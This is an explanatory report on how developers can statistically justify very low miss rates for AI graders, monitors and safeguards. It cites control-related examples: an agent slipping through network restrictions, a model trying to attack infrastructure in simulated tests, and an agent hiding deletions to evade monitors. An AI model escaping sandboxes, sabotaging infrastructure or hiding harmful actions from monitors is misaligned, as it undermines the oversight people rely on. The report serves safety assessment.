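An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the rate is no higher than some very low value ε. The calculation then uses the least favourable prior that fits this statement. After N trials without a failure,

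Confidence that the rate is at most p ≥ θ(1 − ε)^N/[θ(1 − ε)^N + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^N]

The least favourable prior assigns probability θ to a failure rate of exactly ε, because a clean record is less likely at ε than at any other acceptable rate. It assigns the remaining probability to a rate just above p, where a clean record is more likely than at any other unacceptable rate. The table shows how many clean trials an assessor needs for 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a billion, when ε is one in 10 billion.

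| Confidence beforehand, θ | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 billion |
| 80% | 1.7 billion |
| 90% | 830 million |
| 94% | 210 million |

An assessor who starts at 50% confidence needs no fewer test cases than the rule of three requires. The number falls substantially only for assessors who were already nearly convinced.

Developers can use this method for language models, but they would struggle to justify a high θ. The obvious evidence for one is an earlier version's record, which GPT-6.1 Astra shows can be unreliable. The grader also limits how confident an assessor can become. If there is a 10% chance that the grader never detects the failure in question, an assessor who starts at 50% confidence cannot get above 91%.

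### Proving part of the problem away

A developer who can prove that most inputs never cause a failure only has to test the rest. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines proof and testing in a tool called DiSE, which divides a program's possible inputs into regions. An automated solver tries to prove that the program behaves the same way throughout each region, and DiSE samples from the regions where the proof fails.

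In the introductory example, a safety monitor receives whole numbers, and small numbers are far more common. The solver can prove with one query that every input below 50 leads to the same safe result. Those inputs make up 99.43% of the total, so only about one random input in 176 is 50 or above. A test that draws only from that region is therefore 176 times as informative as one that draws from all inputs.

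If the unproven inputs have a total probability w, and the limit on the failure rate is τ, the number of clean trials needed falls from 3/τ to 3w/τ. For a limit of one in a billion:

| Share of inputs left unproven, w | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| all | 3 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 in a billion | none |

Ray and Thakkar derived these figures from the formulas and did not test them experimentally. They ran DiSE on 126 small public benchmark programs, and it found the exact failure rate for 59 of them. Sampling alone never found the exact rate, but it gave a narrower interval than DiSE on 62 of the 126 programs.

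The method needs a deterministic program, a finite set of integer inputs and a known probability for each input. A language model's random seed can count as another input, so randomness is not the main obstacle. But the tool cannot handle the floating-point arithmetic that models run on, nobody knows the distribution of future prompts, and a solver has no formal definition of a harmful answer to check against. Of the 601 programs originally in the benchmark collection, the researchers had to leave out 158 for using features such as pointers and floating-point numbers and 147 for running too long.

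Partial proof is more realistic for the ordinary software around a model. A developer might prove that no output can leave the system until the grader has passed it, which would establish one of the assumptions behind the second claim. Access controls can also serve as w. If the developer can prove that the permission system lets the file agent delete data in only one task in 1,000, all testing for deletions can focus on those tasks.

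### Adding barriers and limiting the damage

Independent barriers seem to be the solution that requires the least testing. Suppose three barriers each fail once in 1,000 attempts. About 3,000 trials of each barrier without a failure would support that figure, and if the barriers fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion attempts. The developer would then seem to need only 9,000 trials to support a claim that would otherwise take about three billion.

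Butler and Finelli rejected this shortcut for software. Engineers had proposed running several separately written programs side by side, expecting that they would rarely fail together. Confirming that the programs fail independently at such low rates requires testing for joint failures, which takes as many trials as testing the whole system. Even a slight correlation can make the calculation badly wrong. Two barriers that each fail once in 1,000 trials fail together once in a million if they are independent, but 11 times as often if their failures have a correlation of only 0.01. Most of the correlations between language-model judges in the previous section were far higher.

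Adding a different kind of barrier is more promising than adding a second grader. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) on clusters cut off from the internet, with monitoring as a further layer. A network block does not depend on recognising a harmful output, so it could stop a failure that every grader would miss. Network blocks can still fail, as in September, when an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

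For the file agent, a sandbox that contained 99% of the failures the grader misses would cut the bound from 3.7 a year to 0.04. The 99% has to hold for those failures in particular, because a deletion that the agent hides in an innocent-looking script may get past both the grader and the sandbox.

Showing that damage is limited takes less statistical evidence than showing that a grader's miss rate is low. If a backup reduces the loss from one deletion a thousandfold, expected harm falls as much as if the miss rate had fallen a thousandfold. The developer can test the backup directly, without waiting for a rare failure. Spending caps, reversible actions and narrow permissions limit damage from other agents in a similar way. These measures don't limit the harm from dangerous information, because the developer can't take back instructions for a weapon once a user has read them.

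### What developers and standard-setters ask for

OpenAI's recent requirements concern coverage and speed more than sensitivity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company extended monitoring in August to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and refer suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern being identified. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

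An auditor could verify the coverage from logs. The deadlines limit the damage only from failures that the monitors detect.

OpenAI went further in September with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company wants developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines do not cover deployment.

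In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Bu Shuqing reports that developers should have a high-recall monitoring system that catches known kinds of misaligned behaviour, and that a run should pause automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. Neither news account gives a minimum recall, the number of known failures to test or a confidence interval. The restriction to known kinds also leaves open whether the grader would catch others.

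The guidelines include a better tool for that question, a written dissent. Before senior leaders review a safety case, another team member writes a dissent that looks for flaws in it and independently assesses the risk. Any one of the leaders can then veto the run. A dissenter could concentrate on the assumptions that no test can check, such as whether the known failures resemble real ones. Bu adds that auditors should have enough access to verify the case. Mowshowitz welcomes the guidelines but thinks that even full compliance would not amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced systems.

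OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the rollout began, reports test results for a model with critical cyber capabilities. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated tasks that tempted models to attack the surrounding infrastructure, Sol tried in 56% of tests and Astra never did. The text doesn't give the number of tests behind these percentages. If there were 50 tests, Astra's true rate of attempts could be as high as 5.8%, while with 1,000 tests it could be no higher than 0.3%.

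OpenAI also describes classifiers that stop cyber misuse and unauthorized actions, but it gives no miss rate for them in the text and refers readers to the system card for further detail. That rate matters because the model failed to refuse 8.5% of the jailbreak requests. If the classifiers missed 5% of those, about one jailbreak request in 235 would get through, and if they missed half, about one in 24 would. The miss rate has to be measured on requests that the model did not refuse, since those may also be the hardest for a classifier to catch.

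OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several kinds of test that could supply better evidence: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of internal traffic, and red-teaming. Recorded incidents can serve as known failures, and audits could find missed failures if they include traffic that the monitors did not flag.

In *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, recommends that developers test their safeguards on shared benchmarks, give results for each category of biological risk, and state the false positive rate on benign prompts. It also recommends separate results for each major way of offering a model, because the safeguards may differ. Results for each category would reveal a weakness that a good average could hide, and shared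 benchmarks would make companies' figures comparable. GovAI's summary doesn't mention miss rates, sample sizes or confidence intervals, although a benchmark of harmful prompts would yield a miss rate.

Developers may not have a common pass mark for some time. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI wants developers to prove their safeguards at agreed capability thresholds, beginning with how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not proposed the exact threshold or what would count as passing. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. That body could write such requirements.

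STARD 2015, a checklist for medical studies of diagnostic tests, is a model for reporting a grader's results. Investigators who follow it publish the full table of test results against true diagnoses, explain how they chose the sample size, and give a confidence interval for each accuracy estimate.

### The minimum a report should state

A reader can check a claim about a grader only if the developer publishes the counts behind it. The table lists the minimum to publish, using the file agent as an example.

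| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The failure class, and who decides what belongs to it | deleting stored data without permission; two reviewers |
| Versions and dates | agent, grader, grader's prompt and threshold, all as of September |
| Known failures tested and missed, for each severity class | 368 tested, 0 missed, all severe |
| Where the known failures came from, and how many are distinct | 40 from incidents, 328 written by three teams; no paraphrases |
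| Whether they influenced the grader, and how many graders the developer tried on them | no influence; one grader |
| Benign outputs tested and wrongly flagged | 100,000 tested, 98 flagged |
| Outputs graded, and how the developer chose them | 10 million, at random from September's traffic |
| Flags raised, reviewed and confirmed | 10,020 raised, all reviewed, 0 confirmed |
| Passed outputs checked, and failures found | 3,000 at random, 0 found |
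| What happens to flagged outputs and to those with no verdict | blocked in both cases |
| Confidence level, and how the developer split the error | 95%, with 2.5% for each bound |
| Assumptions that nobody could test | known failures resemble real ones; next year resembles September |

A reader can use these entries to recalculate both claims or to substitute a more pessimistic miss rate. The reader could do neither if the developer reported only "100% recall". That phrase would also describe a grader that caught 12 of 12 known failures, and the bound on releases would then be 133 a year instead of 3.7.
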